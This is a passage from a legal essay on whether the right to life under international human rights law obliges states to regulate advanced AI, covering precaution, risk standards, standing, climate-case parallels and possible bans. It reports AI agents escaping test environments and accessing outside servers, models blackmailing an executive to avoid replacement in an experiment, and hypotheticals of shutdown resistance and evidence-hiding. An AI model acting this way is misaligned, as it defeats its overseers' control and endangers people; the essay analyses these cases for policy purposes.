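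One reason to base the argument on human rights law is that it has courts and committees that can hear complaints. A lawyer who relied on other parts of international law would struggle to find a tribunal with jurisdiction over a dangerous technology.

### From a ban on killing to a duty to regulate

The argument has five steps:

1. Article 6 of the ICCPR forbids arbitrary killing, but this ban binds only states and people who act for them, not private AI companies.
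2. States must also protect people's lives from private companies and from dangers that no human controls.
3. They owe this protection to people abroad if the danger comes from their own territory.
4. Precaution requires them to act against grave and irreversible dangers without waiting for scientific proof.
5. Advanced AI may pose such a danger, so states must regulate its development.

A government that builds advanced AI itself is directly bound by the ban on arbitrary killing. Druzin and colleagues argue that no aim could justify an AI programme that ended in extinction, because the result would be out of proportion to any benefit. That is true of the result, but a government has to decide whether to start the programme without knowing how it will end. Similarly, a city that runs ambulances knows that one will eventually kill a pedestrian. That death would not be proportionate, but running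 the ambulances is lawful because the risk is small, the benefit is large and the drivers take care. A court would have to judge an AI programme in the same way, which means considering how likely the disaster was.

The duty to protect life from others has firmer support. In *General comment No. 36* (2018), the UN Human Rights Committee tells states to protect life from all reasonably foreseeable threats, including those from private companies. The Committee's examples go beyond killings to include disease, hunger and industrial accidents. It also asks states to prepare, when necessary, for massive cyberattacks that disrupt essential services.

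The European Court of Human Rights applied the duty to a mudslide in *Budayeva v Russia* (2008). Officials in the Caucasus town of Tyrnyauz had ignored scientists' advice to repair a dam that held back mud, and had set up no warning system. Mud buried part of the town in July 2000, and the official death toll was eight. Druzin and colleagues infer that the duty would also cover a rogue AI system, even one no longer under human control.

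The inference is reasonable, although an AI model is more like a badly run factory than a mudslide, because a company chooses to make it. This difference strengthens the argument, because the judges in *Budayeva* gave governments more leeway over natural disasters than over dangerous activities that people carry out. In *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), experts had warned the authorities that methane might explode at a rubbish tip in Istanbul. It exploded about two years later, killing 39 people in the neighbouring slum, and the court held Turkey responsible.

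In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) also use the Committee's comment and European case law to derive a duty to protect people from catastrophic AI harm. They mainly ask whether the law could still require an off-switch if a future AI system had legal rights. They think it could, because governments would have to weigh those rights against people's right to protection.

Extending this duty across borders is more controversial. The Committee wrote that a state must regulate activities on its territory, including those of companies, if they have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable impact" on the lives of people abroad. According to Northeastern University School of Law's *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance on Right to Life* (2018), this arguably expands the usual test, which asks whether the state has power or effective control over the person concerned.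 The Inter-American Court took a similar view of environmental damage in 2017. But in *Duarte Agostinho v Portugal and 32 Others* (2024), the European Court refused to let six young Portuguese people sue 32 other countries over those countries' greenhouse gas emissions.

This disagreement matters less for loss of control than it seems. A model that endangers everyone also endangers people in the country where a company built it, and that country clearly has to protect them. Protecting them from extinction would protect everyone else too. The cross-border duty matters mainly for deciding who can bring a complaint, and for smaller disasters that would harm only people abroad.

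### Does precaution require action or only allow it?

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference on the environment in 1992. Read literally, it says that a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures, but it does not create a duty to act. Druzin and colleagues argue that precaution has since become a general principle of international law, and that it applies to AI as well as to pollution.

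The precautionary principle has some support in international law. Treaties on the climate, the oceans, chemicals and biotechnology contain it, and in 2011 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend towards making it customary law. EU courts go further and treat precaution as a duty. In a 2016 case about electronic cigarettes, the Court of Justice held that the authorities had to act as soon as they learned of serious scientific information about a new product's potential risks.

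Druzin and colleagues also record contrary opinions in their footnotes. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel observed that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general or customary principle. Arie Trouwborst, an expert on environmental law, has argued that in general international law the principle covers only the environment. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, held in a 2010 dispute over pulp mills that a precautionary approach did not shift the burden of proof. Druzin and colleagues would like to shift the burden to AI developers, who should know most about their own models, but concede that this reading does not have enough international support.

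Precaution by itself probably does not oblige states to regulate AI, but the argument can succeed even if precaution is not a general principle. In its 2025 opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice treated precaution as part of due diligence, so a state that disregards plausible signs of a risk has not been diligent. The right to life already requires due diligence. A lawyer therefore only has to show that diligence means the same thing for AI's dangers to human life as it does for dangers to the environment.

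Druzin and colleagues rely partly on *Tătar v Romania* (2009) for the link with human rights. In January 2000, a gold-processing plant in Baia Mare spilled a large amount of water containing cyanide. A man living nearby believed the plant's chemicals had worsened his son's asthma. The European Court did not think he had proved this, but it still found a violation because Romania had neither properly assessed the plant's risks nor informed the public about them. The judges mentioned the precautionary principle in their reasoning.

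The case shows that people can win without proving that a danger has made them ill. But the judges relied on the right to private and family life rather than the right to life, and the danger was a known poison that had already leaked. The case is therefore weak support for a duty under the right to life to protect people from an AI model that has not yet hurt anyone.

General Comment 36 contains a closer parallel in its passage on autonomous weapons. The UN Human Rights Committee said that states should not develop and operate such weapons if they lack human compassion and judgment, unless it has been established that their use would conform with the right to life. Although the Committee told states to pay due regard to precaution only in a paragraph on the environment, this standard puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the weapon. A company could reply that weapons, unlike chatbots,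 are built to kill. That distinction is fair for most models, but less so for one that could take over the computers a hospital depends on.

Even if precaution does not oblige states to restrict the training of advanced AI models, it gives those that do a defence against any complaint that they are obstructing trade. In a 2001 case about asbestos, the WTO's Appellate Body held that a state may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists when it sets health policy. So a government probably does not have to wait for a scientific consensus on AI before acting.

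Critics object that precaution can also be an argument against regulation. The Committee tells states to address life-threatening diseases such as malaria and tuberculosis, and UNESCO's recommendation encourages them to use AI for this purpose. If a pause in AI development delays a malaria vaccine by two years, people will die whom an earlier vaccine would have saved.

Druzin and colleagues answer by citing Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar known for criticising the precautionary principle. Sunstein thinks the strong form of the principle is paralysing because it forbids both regulating and not regulating. But he makes an exception for possible catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, and recommends a large margin of safety for them. Irreversibility is another reason for the exception. It is also a reason for companies to address a harm first under the UN Guiding Principles.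 A society that delays a vaccine can still produce it later, although people will have died in the meantime, whereas a society that loses control of its AI systems may never regain it. The objection is stronger against a ban on all advanced AI than against testing, which causes much less delay.

### Three standards of risk

The argument depends most on how much a government must know about a danger before it has to act. Courts and UN bodies have used three different standards.

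The hardest of the three tests to meet comes from *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998). A teacher in London became obsessed with a pupil and eventually shot and wounded the boy and killed his father. The family complained that the police had ignored the warning signs. The European Court held that a state violates the right to life if its officials knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to an identified person's life and failed to take reasonable measures. It decided that the police had not had enough warning. Alexander and Simon nonetheless cite *Osman* in support of a duty to protect people from AI.

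General Comment 36 requires only that a threat to life be reasonably foreseeable, not that it be immediate, and a state may violate Article 6 even if nobody dies. Druzin and colleagues point to *Daniel Billy v Australia* (2022), in which Torres Strait islanders complained about rising seas. The Human Rights Committee was willing to consider dangers 10 to 15 years away, but it did not find a violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islands. It did find violations of the islanders' rights to family life, home and culture. A government could likewise argue that it still has several years to prepare for the dangers of AI, though it would have to show that it was using that time to do so.

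The most lenient standard requires "plausible indications of potential risks". The Tribunal for the Law of the Sea used this phrase in 2011 about states that sponsor companies to mine the deep seabed, and the International Court of Justice adopted it for climate change in 2025. In 1941, the arbitrators in *Trail Smelter* had set a much higher standard, requiring "clear and convincing evidence" of an injury.

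| Standard | What the government must know | Does an advanced model meet it before it escapes? |
|---|---|---|
| Real and immediate risk | Particular people may soon be killed | Almost certainly not |
| Reasonably foreseeable threat | A careful government would expect that people might die, though perhaps not soon | Arguably |
| Plausible indications of risk | Credible evidence suggests that serious harm is possible | Probably |

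The law of the sea and environmental law therefore offer Druzin and colleagues the most favourable standard, and a human rights court the least. That court loosened its test a little in its 2024 climate judgment. According to the Cambridge International Law Journal, it said that a "real and imminent" risk could mean a "serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable threat to life". But the threat must still be fairly close to the complainant, both materially and in time.

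### Eight million expected deaths

None of the three legal standards is based on expected deaths, the number of possible deaths multiplied by their probability. Many people who worry about human extinction do reason this way. A 0.1% chance that AI will kill all 8 billion people amounts to 8 million expected deaths, so by this reasoning even a small chance of extinction deserves more attention than almost anything else a government does.

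Suppose a man tells the police he will shoot his neighbour tonight, and there is a 50% chance that he means it. The expected number of deaths is 0.5. A 0.1% chance that AI causes human extinction amounts to about 8 million expected deaths, 16 million times as many. Under *Osman*, the police must protect the neighbour because the neighbour is an identified person in immediate danger, but the government need do nothing about AI. AI puts everyone at risk, but nobody can say when extinction might happen, and each person's own risk is only 0.1%, roughly an American's risk of dying in traffic over eight or nine years.

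The figure of 8 million expected deaths also does not show that a threat is reasonably foreseeable or that the indications of a risk are plausible, because a government can multiply 0.1% by 8 billion without any good reason to believe the 0.1% estimate. If one official guessed the 0.1% and another derived it from years of testing, both would calculate 8 million expected deaths, but only the second would have the evidence required.

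The International Court of Justice came closest to an expected-value rule when it said that states should assess the probability and severity of harm together. The more probable and serious the harm, the more care a state must take. Druzin and colleagues can therefore reasonably argue that the severity of extinction makes up for some uncertainty about its likelihood. But the court gave no formula and treated the combined assessment as one factor among others.

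There is a good reason not to measure a risk by multiplying its probability by the number of deaths it would cause. A one-in-a-billion chance of extinction amounts to about eight expected deaths, the same as the official toll of the mudslide in Tyrnyauz. If the law treated these alike, anyone who could imagine a terrible enough disaster could demand that the state prevent it, however weak the evidence. The state would have no way to choose between thousands of such demands.

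Expected deaths can help determine how much a state must do once it has a duty to act. The UN Human Rights Committee requires measures that are reasonable and do not impose a disproportionate burden. Suppose mandatory testing costs a country $1 billion and reduces the chance of extinction from 0.1% to 0.09%. That would prevent 800,000 expected deaths at $1,250 each, far less than most spending on road safety or medicine costs per death prevented. The government would struggle to argue that the burden was disproportionate. It could still dispute the probabilities, and nobody could show with today's evidence that either figure was right.

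### Who could bring a case

A court can hold a state to its duty only if someone with standing brings a case. Extinction would leave nobody to sue, so claimants would have to sue beforehand, when it is hardest to show that they are victims.

The Human Rights Committee has already dealt with a similar case, that of nuclear weapons. Its 1984 comment, reproduced in *General Comments and Recommendations*, described their design, testing, manufacture, possession and deployment as among the greatest threats to the right to life. It also raised the concern that human or mechanical error might set them off. But when 6,588 people complained about nuclear weapons in the Netherlands, the Committee rejected their case in 1993 without deciding whether the weapons violated Article 6. It held that the complainants were not victims, because their right to life had not been violated and faced no imminent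 prospect of violation. The Committee may have dropped imminence from the duty to protect life, but imminence still matters when people try to bring a complaint.

The climate cases are more promising. An association of older Swiss women and four of its members argued that Switzerland was doing too little about global warming, which makes heatwaves more frequent, and that heatwaves are especially dangerous at their age. In *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights set an "especially high threshold" for individuals, who must show that climate change affects them intensely and that they have a pressing need for individual protection. The four women did not meet this threshold, but the court let the association sue on behalf of people whom climate change threatens.

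The association then won its case at the European Court of Human Rights. The judges found by 16 votes to 1 that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life, and unanimously found that Swiss courts had wrongly refused to hear the association's case, according to the court's *Violations of the European Convention for failing to implement sufficient measures* (2024). They did not decide whether Switzerland had also violated the right to life.

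An individual who sued over loss of control would probably do worse than the four women, who could at least argue that heat was more dangerous to them than to younger people. Extinction threatens everyone equally. An association might do better if it was dedicated to the subject and properly represented people at risk. But the judges wrote these rules specifically for climate change and insisted that they were not allowing an *actio popularis*, a lawsuit that anyone may bring in the public interest. They might not make a second exception for a danger on which scientists agree much less.

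The association would also need a suitable defendant. The United States and China are outside the European Court's jurisdiction, and neither lets individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee. The United Kingdom is a better candidate because it is subject to the European Court and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

The Netherlands may be better still. In 2019, in a case brought by the environmental foundation Urgenda, its Supreme Court ordered the government to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The court relied on the right to life and the right to private and family life, and held that a risk can be "immediate" even if it will take decades to materialise, provided that it directly threatens the people concerned. The Netherlands has no leading AI developer, but it is home to ASML, which makes the machines needed to produce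 the most advanced AI chips. A foundation could ask a court to order stricter export controls on those machines. Judges might well consider that a question for politicians, but the Dutch government could hardly claim that it had not foreseen the danger, since it published the September 2026 call for mandatory testing.

States can also complain about each other. The International Court of Justice held that states owe their duty to prevent climate harm to the international community as a whole, as Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* explains. If states also owed the international community a duty to prevent harm from AI, a country that AI had not yet harmed could object to another's negligence. But the court hears disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor China has given the general consent that would let another country sue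 it over AI.

An advisory opinion would avoid this problem. Vanuatu, a Pacific island state, led the campaign that persuaded the UN General Assembly to request the climate opinion. A group of worried governments could ask the Assembly to request a similar opinion on advanced AI even if the United States objected, because no country has a veto there. The opinion would not be binding, but national judges would take it seriously, and it would settle some of the arguments about precaution.

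None of these routes protects people who have not been born. The Human Rights Committee and the International Court of Justice both mention future generations when they discuss the environment. The European Court acknowledged that later generations would bear a heavier burden from climate change, but said that a state's legal obligations under the European Convention extend to people now alive. Extinction raises a further difficulty, because the people it prevents from being born will never exist to hold rights. Druzin and colleagues use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which includes the permanent loss of humanity's future potential. The right to life can cover the deaths of the 8 billion people now alive, but not the loss of that potential.

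### How far the climate cases help

Loss of control resembles climate change in some respects. The damage could cross every border, harm huge numbers of people who did not cause it, and be irreversible. The International Court of Justice held that states have a duty to prevent harm even when many public and private actors contribute to it and nobody can say exactly what each one's share of responsibility is. A government therefore could not escape its duty by pointing out that other countries are racing to build more capable models.

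The Inter-American Court's 2025 opinion sets out a standard of "enhanced" due diligence, which the UN human rights office has already applied to AI. A majority of the judges went further and held that states may never permit conduct that irreversibly damages the balance of the ecosystem on which life depends. A lawyer could argue that uncontrolled AI endangers the same conditions of life. But the opinion concerns nature, so the lawyer would have to explain how a model's escape would damage it.

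Responsibility is easier to trace for AI than for climate change. Greenhouse gases come from billions of cars, farms and boilers, while only a small number of companies can train the most advanced AI models, so a government would have few companies to supervise.

The comparison is much weaker on the science. Judges in the climate proceedings could rely on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed the research since 1988 and whose summaries governments approve line by line. Members of the International Court of Justice met past and present IPCC authors before the hearings, which probably made them more confident about the science, according to Foster's *Science and the Precautionary Principle*. The Court then called the IPCC's reports the best available science and made the standard of diligence stricter because of their findings. No body of comparable authority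 has yet said how likely a loss of control is or what would prevent it.

Greenhouse gases can also be measured, and governments have agreed to try to limit warming to 1.5°C. Switzerland lost partly because it had not calculated how much more it could emit. A judge looking for the same fault in an AI policy would have no comparable quantity to use, because computing power is only an indirect measure of danger and no treaty sets an acceptable level of risk.

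Finally, climate change is already killing people. The claimants argued about how fast and how far a known harm would grow, and could use past heatwaves as evidence. Someone who sues over loss of control has to persuade the judge that a new kind of harm could occur at all.

### What governments could foresee by late 2026

This last task became easier in 2026. According to UN Geneva's *From AI to 'killer robots'*, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned in its preliminary report in June that AI might do catastrophic damage, either through misuse or by acting on its own. The panel also said the technology was developing faster than scientists could understand it or governments could adapt. In July the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, told governments in Geneva that tests had shown advanced models deceiving people and recognising when they were being tested.

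The panel may eventually do for AI what the IPCC does for the climate, but it is much newer and has not produced comparable estimates. Its warning that catastrophe is possible helps to show plausible indications of a risk, but does not show that catastrophe is probable. Either side in court can use the claim that science is lagging behind AI. A government can argue that nobody knew enough to act, while a claimant can argue that the government knew it was ignorant and still let companies continue.

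During 2026, AI models left the environments in which developers were testing them and gained access to outside systems without permission. Governments could previously say that escape was only a theory, but it is now a known type of accident. Officials who do nothing about it are in a similar position to those in Istanbul after experts warned about methane. The 21 governments that mentioned such escapes in their September statement would find it particularly hard to deny knowing about them. Türk has also expressed concern about existential risk.

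The right-to-life argument, however, depends on a model escaping, continuing to run when people try to stop it, and then doing something that kills people. These incidents are good evidence that a model can escape, but weaker evidence for the later steps, since nobody died and the developers were able to respond. The Turkish officials, by contrast, only had to foresee an explosion at their own rubbish tip, because engineers already knew that methane explodes.

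For this reason, it is now reasonably foreseeable that an advanced model will escape again and cause serious damage, perhaps including deaths if it disrupts a hospital or a power grid. It is harder to say the same of human extinction. A lawyer would therefore do better to base a case on smaller disasters, which the Human Rights Committee's standard covers more clearly. This need not weaken the protection against extinction much, because many of the same precautions, such as reliable ways to contain and shut down a model, guard against both.

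### What the duty would require

Druzin and colleagues conclude from *Budayeva* and similar cases that states must continuously assess risks and set up a legal framework for the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities. States must also investigate fatal accidents and provide a remedy. Druzin and colleagues deliberately do not say which regulations states should adopt, but for AI these duties would probably mean that a government must know who is training the most capable models, have those models independently tested, require developers to report escapes and be able to order a shutdown.

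The duty to find out about the risk has the best support. In the context of climate change, the International Court of Justice held that states must actively seek the scientific information they need to judge how probable and serious a harm is. The same reasoning applies more strongly where less is known. A government cannot refuse to test advanced models and then rely on the lack of evidence that they are dangerous. The court also expects more of states with more money and expertise, so the United States, China and Britain would have to do more than a country with no AI industry.

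A duty to ban advanced AI is much harder to derive from the right to life than a duty to regulate it. Judges generally let governments choose how to protect life. Even after ruling against Switzerland in a climate case, the European Court of Human Rights let it choose its own climate measures, supervised by other governments. A state could violate the right to life by having no rules for advanced AI, but it could probably comply by requiring strict testing and supervision instead of a ban. States would be legally obliged to ban it only if no milder measure could reduce the danger enough.

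Due diligence requires a state to make a proper effort, not to succeed. A government that tested every advanced model, supervised the developers and acted on what it learned would not necessarily have violated the right to life if a model still escaped and killed people.

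## Whether human rights law can say which advanced systems to forbid

The right to life does not determine which models a government should stop, even if the government accepts a duty to protect people from advanced AI. One country might require a license for every training run above a certain amount of computing power, while another might let companies train any model as long as they prove to inspectors that they can shut it down. Both could satisfy Article 6 of the ICCPR, because judges generally let governments choose how to protect life. A company could then legally train a model in the second country that the first would have stopped.

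Human rights lawyers' experience of forbidding AI is almost all about what somebody does to people with a system. The EU's bans on social scoring and on collecting faces from the internet, for example, are both written for cases where someone uses a system on someone else. Loss of control can begin before anyone uses a system that way. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was still testing, and that nobody had aimed at anyone, escaped from a supposedly controlled environment, ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full access to one of them, according to *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’* (Katanich, 2026).

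Human rights law can forbid people to make something, though it rarely does. A 1998 protocol to the Council of Europe's convention on biomedicine prohibits any attempt to create a human being who is genetically identical to another. The ban applies before there is a clone whose rights anyone could violate, and the drafters justified it by human dignity. They could define exactly what they were forbidding because two people either share the same set of genes in their cell nuclei or don't. A similar protocol for AI would need an equally definite description of the forbidden model.

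### Türk's line between acceptable and "too powerful" AI

At an AI summit in India in February 2026, High Commissioner Volker Türk warned mainly about inequality, bias and other real-world harm, as Sharma (2026) reported in *AI must be based on inclusivity, accountability and global standards*. He suggested a limit for the models themselves when he opened the Human Rights Council's session on 7 September. In that speech, *HRC 63* (2026), he called AI "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to stop them turning it off. He also said he shared industry insiders' concern that advanced AI could endanger humanity's existence, and called for red lines and independent verification.

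He did not explain how the catastrophe would happen. According to The Nightly's *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’*, a spokeswoman for his office said failures of powerful systems could disrupt critical infrastructure and democratic institutions. She also said the Hugging Face incident suggested that the abilities of frontier models were advancing faster than safeguards.

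Türk named no company in the speech, although The Next Web reported that he did. Gizmodo traces the first of his examples to that incident and to Anthropic's admission that Claude had got into the systems of three organisations. The second probably comes from an experiment Anthropic published in 2025. The company put 16 models, its own and its competitors', in charge of email at a fictional firm. Each model could read that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Many threatened to expose the affair, and in one version Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs. Anthropic had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement.

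Several of those models were already on sale. If governments had adopted Türk's examples as red lines in 2025, they would have had to order the companies to withdraw those models or explain why blackmail in a fictional office scenario did not cross those lines.

### The letter of 14 September

A week after the speech, Türk sent an open letter to states and AI developers. By then the subject was already in the news. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned, warning that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Another employee, who stayed, put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%, according to The New Indian Express' *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had then published an essay urging the industry to give safeguards time to catch up.

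Türk wrote that voluntary self-regulation was "nowhere near sufficient". Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026) reports that he asked the countries hosting frontier companies to do three things:

- require companies to report serious incidents;
- verify what AI systems can do;
- make human rights due diligence compulsory.

He said that these few states had "a particular obligation" to make the companies act responsibly and hold them to account. China and the United States, he argued, should align their rules so that companies do not gain by moving to whichever country is laxer. He wanted governments to work through international bodies and base their action on human rights law, and he listed the rights to life, food, privacy, health and security as under threat.

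All three requests are conditions on development, so a company could meet them all and keep training the same model. California already requires incident reports, and the EU requires both incident reports and testing. The requests would still help with red lines, because a government needs to know about escapes to tell when a model has crossed one.

The heads of OpenAI and xAI and leaders at Google endorsed Amodei's essay that week, which also called for outside evaluation and for cooperation between companies and between governments. Global Issues reports that Türk welcomed the essay and added that governments had to act as well. Government action matters because a company can usually end its contract with an evaluator, but it can't end an inspection that the law requires.

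Governments came closest to answering on 22 September, when 21 of them called for mandatory testing. Such testing would cover much of what Türk meant by verification. Neither China nor the United States, the two countries he had singled out, signed the call.

Türk returned to the subject at a summit in Geneva on 19 November. *AI being run in a 'mediaeval' way* (Ayobami, 2026) quotes him as saying that there were still no common rules "to pace or steer AI development" and that five technology companies owned more than 70% of the world's AI computing capacity. He warned that AI might soon be able to cut off a whole country's infrastructure, either by itself or in the wrong hands. He pointed out that a bottle of milk has to pass layers of tests before it reaches a shop. When people discuss the chances that AI will cause civilisation to collapse, he said, "we need to ask: who decides what chances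 we take?"

### Whether this is legal reasoning

The Next Web reads Türk's line as a capability threshold and says that the EU's prohibitions all concern how people use AI on other people, not what a system may be capable of. The EU's nudification ban is a partial exception, because a general image generator can violate it by being too easy to misuse.

Türk's own examples, escape and blackmail, are behaviours, so "powerful" is the wrong word for them. A limit on capability would stop a highly capable model that may never try to escape, but allow a fairly weak one that can escape from a badly secured test environment. The examples fit better among the prohibited behaviours in the Global Call for AI Red Lines than among thresholds based on computing power.

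A rule about behaviour has its own drawback, because the regulator learns that a model is forbidden only when it misbehaves. That is acceptable if the first escape only compromises some servers and embarrasses a company, but the rule is useless if the first escape is a disaster.

To use human rights law to decide which systems to ban, a lawyer would have to name the right at stake, show that the state knew or should have known of the danger, and explain why no milder measure would be enough. Türk's speech does none of this. The letter names the rights, and the incidents and the warnings from Anthropic's staff are decent evidence of what governments could foresee. But neither the letter nor this evidence explains why a model that has escaped once is unacceptable, when OpenAI could take the milder step of building a stronger test environment and continuing.

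The UN's own texts can fill the gap. In 2021, Michelle Bachelet's office asked states to ban AI applications that nobody can operate in compliance with human rights law. Operating a machine includes being able to stop it. If a developer has tried every available way of shutting a model down and failed, nobody can operate it in compliance with that law, and under Bachelet's formula states should ban it. If the developer did regain control, as happened in July, the formula supports at most a moratorium until the developer can show that the containment works. Whether to ban a model then depends on whether people can stop it, and its power matters only to the extent that it makes stopping it harder.

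Türk's question about who decides is better grounded in law than the phrase "too powerful". Article 25 of the ICCPR gives citizens the right to take part in public affairs. The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which monitors the ICESCR, went further in a 2020 comment on science, writing that where research is controversial, the public should learn the risks and decide through open debate whether they are acceptable. Hardly any government has held such a debate about frontier models, and a campaigner can fairly call this a failure. But the right to participate affects who chooses which systems to forbid without determining the choice, since a parliament could debate the risk thoroughly and then vote to accept it.

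### Making producers liable instead

In *Narrow Rules are not Enough* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Ondrej Bajgar and Jan Horenovsky propose that anyone who produces an autonomous AI system should have a legal duty to prevent it from violating negative human rights, and should be liable if it does. Negative rights oblige others to refrain from acts such as killing or torture. Legislators would choose a convention that defines these rights, and would not need a list of forbidden models.

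They argue that nobody can foresee the harms of future AI in enough detail to write specific rules against them. A capable system may also follow a narrow rule literally while defeating its purpose. They considered teaching AI systems all human values instead, but doubt that the world could agree on what those are. Most countries, including China, do recognise at least some negative rights, though, even if they justify them differently. Under their proposal, more specific laws would remain, and human rights would cover the cases those laws miss.

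Suppose a city tells an AI agent to reduce its water losses, and the agent closes the valve supplying a care home, killing two residents. There may be no law about AI and water pipes, but under this proposal the producer would be liable because the agent killed people. If a user had ordered the harm, the producer of a sufficiently powerful system might still be liable for not building in a way for it to refuse. If this is impractical, the producer could warn users clearly and pass the responsibility to them.

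Bajgar and Horenovsky also want to build the same standard into AI systems. They observe that the European Court of Human Rights ultimately decides whether any concrete behaviour did or did not violate the Convention. Developers could train a system to predict the effects of each plan, predict whether a body of human judges would call those effects a violation, and drop the plan if so. Case law would supply training examples.

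Human rights case law is an imperfect guide for training an AI system. The European Court of Human Rights upheld Britain's ban on political advertising by nine votes to eight, and a system trained on that decision would learn only which side had the majority. A system that predicts verdicts might also learn that the easiest way to avoid a finding of violation is to leave no evidence. To prevent this, the developer would have to train it to predict what judges would decide if they knew everything, but no court ever has, so there are no examples to learn from.

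Liability also misses some of the cases that matter most here. If a model in a laboratory resists shutdown for an hour, until an engineer cuts the power, nobody's rights have been violated and the producer owes nothing. At the other extreme, the damage may exceed what the producer can pay. If a company worth $100 billion has a model with a 1% chance of causing a $2 trillion disaster, the expected damage is $20 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $1 billion because it cannot lose more than it has. A $5 billion precaution that removed the danger would therefore be well worth it for society but not for the company.

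Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed a partial remedy in a 2024 paper on liability for catastrophic AI risk. AI developers would have to carry insurance, and courts could award punitive damages for small accidents that could easily have been enormous ones. Hugging Face could then have sued for far more than the cost of cleaning its servers. But the judge would have to estimate how close the incident came to a catastrophe, and deciding what to forbid is hard because it requires the same estimate.

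### Harms that do not look like violations

Hin-Yan Liu, a legal scholar in Copenhagen, doubts that human rights can serve as the general safety net. In a 2021 article, *AI Challenges and the Inadequacy of Human Rights Protections*, Liu argued that the AI problems human rights lawyers discuss are the easiest ones, because the law already recognises them. Liu considered the problems nobody has yet described more dangerous, including some that the law's concepts cannot capture. Liu wanted people to search for such harms systematically and to end what Liu called the monopoly of human rights over how we respond to harm and suffering.

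A country's ministries, banks and newspapers might gradually hand their decisions to AI systems because the systems decide better. Each transfer would be voluntary and have a sensible justification. After twenty years, citizens would still vote, but the ministers they elected could not understand or reverse most of what the government did. It would be hard to identify when anyone violated a right, or who did it. Yet this is a form of loss of control, and some people think it is more likely than an AI system suddenly escaping.

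Bajgar and Horenovsky expect new rights to emerge as people come to agree on them. They mention the computer scientist Stuart Russell's suggestion of a right to mental security, which would include a right not to be lied to by AI. This is a reasonable way for law to develop, but people usually agree on a new right after the harm has occurred. Bajgar and Horenovsky argued for general principles because the harms of AI would be hard to foresee and might arrive quickly, so Liu's objection applies in the cases where their proposal is most needed.

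The objection is much weaker against a model that kills people. Killing is one of the oldest harms that legal systems recognise, and the difficulties are proof and timing. Someone who fears sudden catastrophe therefore has less reason to abandon human rights law than someone who fears slow disempowerment.

### A ban on development restricts rights too

A law that forbids companies to build AI systems fitting a certain description would itself limit several human rights. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights protects everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and requires states to respect the freedom that research needs. Article 6 of the same covenant protects the right to earn a living by freely chosen work. If the ban also stops researchers from publishing code or a model's trained parameters, it limits their freedom of expression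 under Article 19 of the ICCPR. An American appeals court recognised computer source code as protected speech in *Junger v Daley* (2000). Training a model is harder to describe as speech, because a training run communicates nothing until someone publishes the result.

The two covenants protect individuals, so a complaint would have to come from an engineer at OpenAI rather than from the company itself. A company could complain under the European Convention. China ratified the economic and social covenant in 2001 and the United States never did, so a researcher in Beijing has, on paper, a better treaty claim to scientific freedom than one in San Francisco. The American would rely instead on the First Amendment, which a court could enforce.

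None of these rights is absolute. Article 4 of the economic and social covenant allows limits set by law to promote the general welfare in a democratic society. In its 2020 comment, the committee that monitors the covenant accepted precaution against serious and effectively irreversible harm but warned that precaution should not prevent beneficial science, so lawyers for and against a ban will quote it.

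Courts have upheld bans on research. In *Parrillo v Italy* (2015), a woman wanted to donate five embryos left over from fertility treatment to science, which Italian law forbade. The European Court found no violation by 16 votes to 1, partly because European countries disagreed about embryos and Italy was entitled to its own view. Governments disagree at least as much about AI. But a ban on advanced AI would shut down most of an industry, a much broader restriction than Italy's law, which blocked one source of material for one kind of experiment.

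A development ban is most likely to fail on clarity. People must be able to know in advance what the law forbids, but developers often do not know what a model can do until they have trained it. If the law forbids an ability, a company may therefore break it by accident. If the law instead limits computing power, the company can tell before training whether it will exceed the limit. But computing power is a poor measure of danger, so such a limit will stop many harmless models, which makes it harder to defend as necessary than a ban on a dangerous ability.

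Legislators can reduce this difficulty by using computing power to decide which developers must apply for permission, and then forbidding only models that fail specified tests at stages during training. A developer whose model fails partway through would have to stop training, but would not be punished for having started.

A ban can easily meet the requirement of a legitimate aim, since Article 19 lists national security, public order and the rights of others. It is harder to show that a ban is suitable. If a ban in one country merely moves the same training run to another, it restricts the freedom of the first country's researchers without making anyone safer, and may leave the model with a more careless developer. An agreement between the main AI states would make each national ban more effective and easier to justify legally.

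A government would have to explain why milder measures, such as licensing, containment and outside testing, are not enough. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* contains an appeal to suspend frontier AI. A suspension is easier to justify than a permanent ban if someone can meet the conditions for lifting it. If the condition is proof that a future model could never escape, a court should assess the moratorium as if it were a permanent ban.

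### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason attacked it in November in an article headed *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*.

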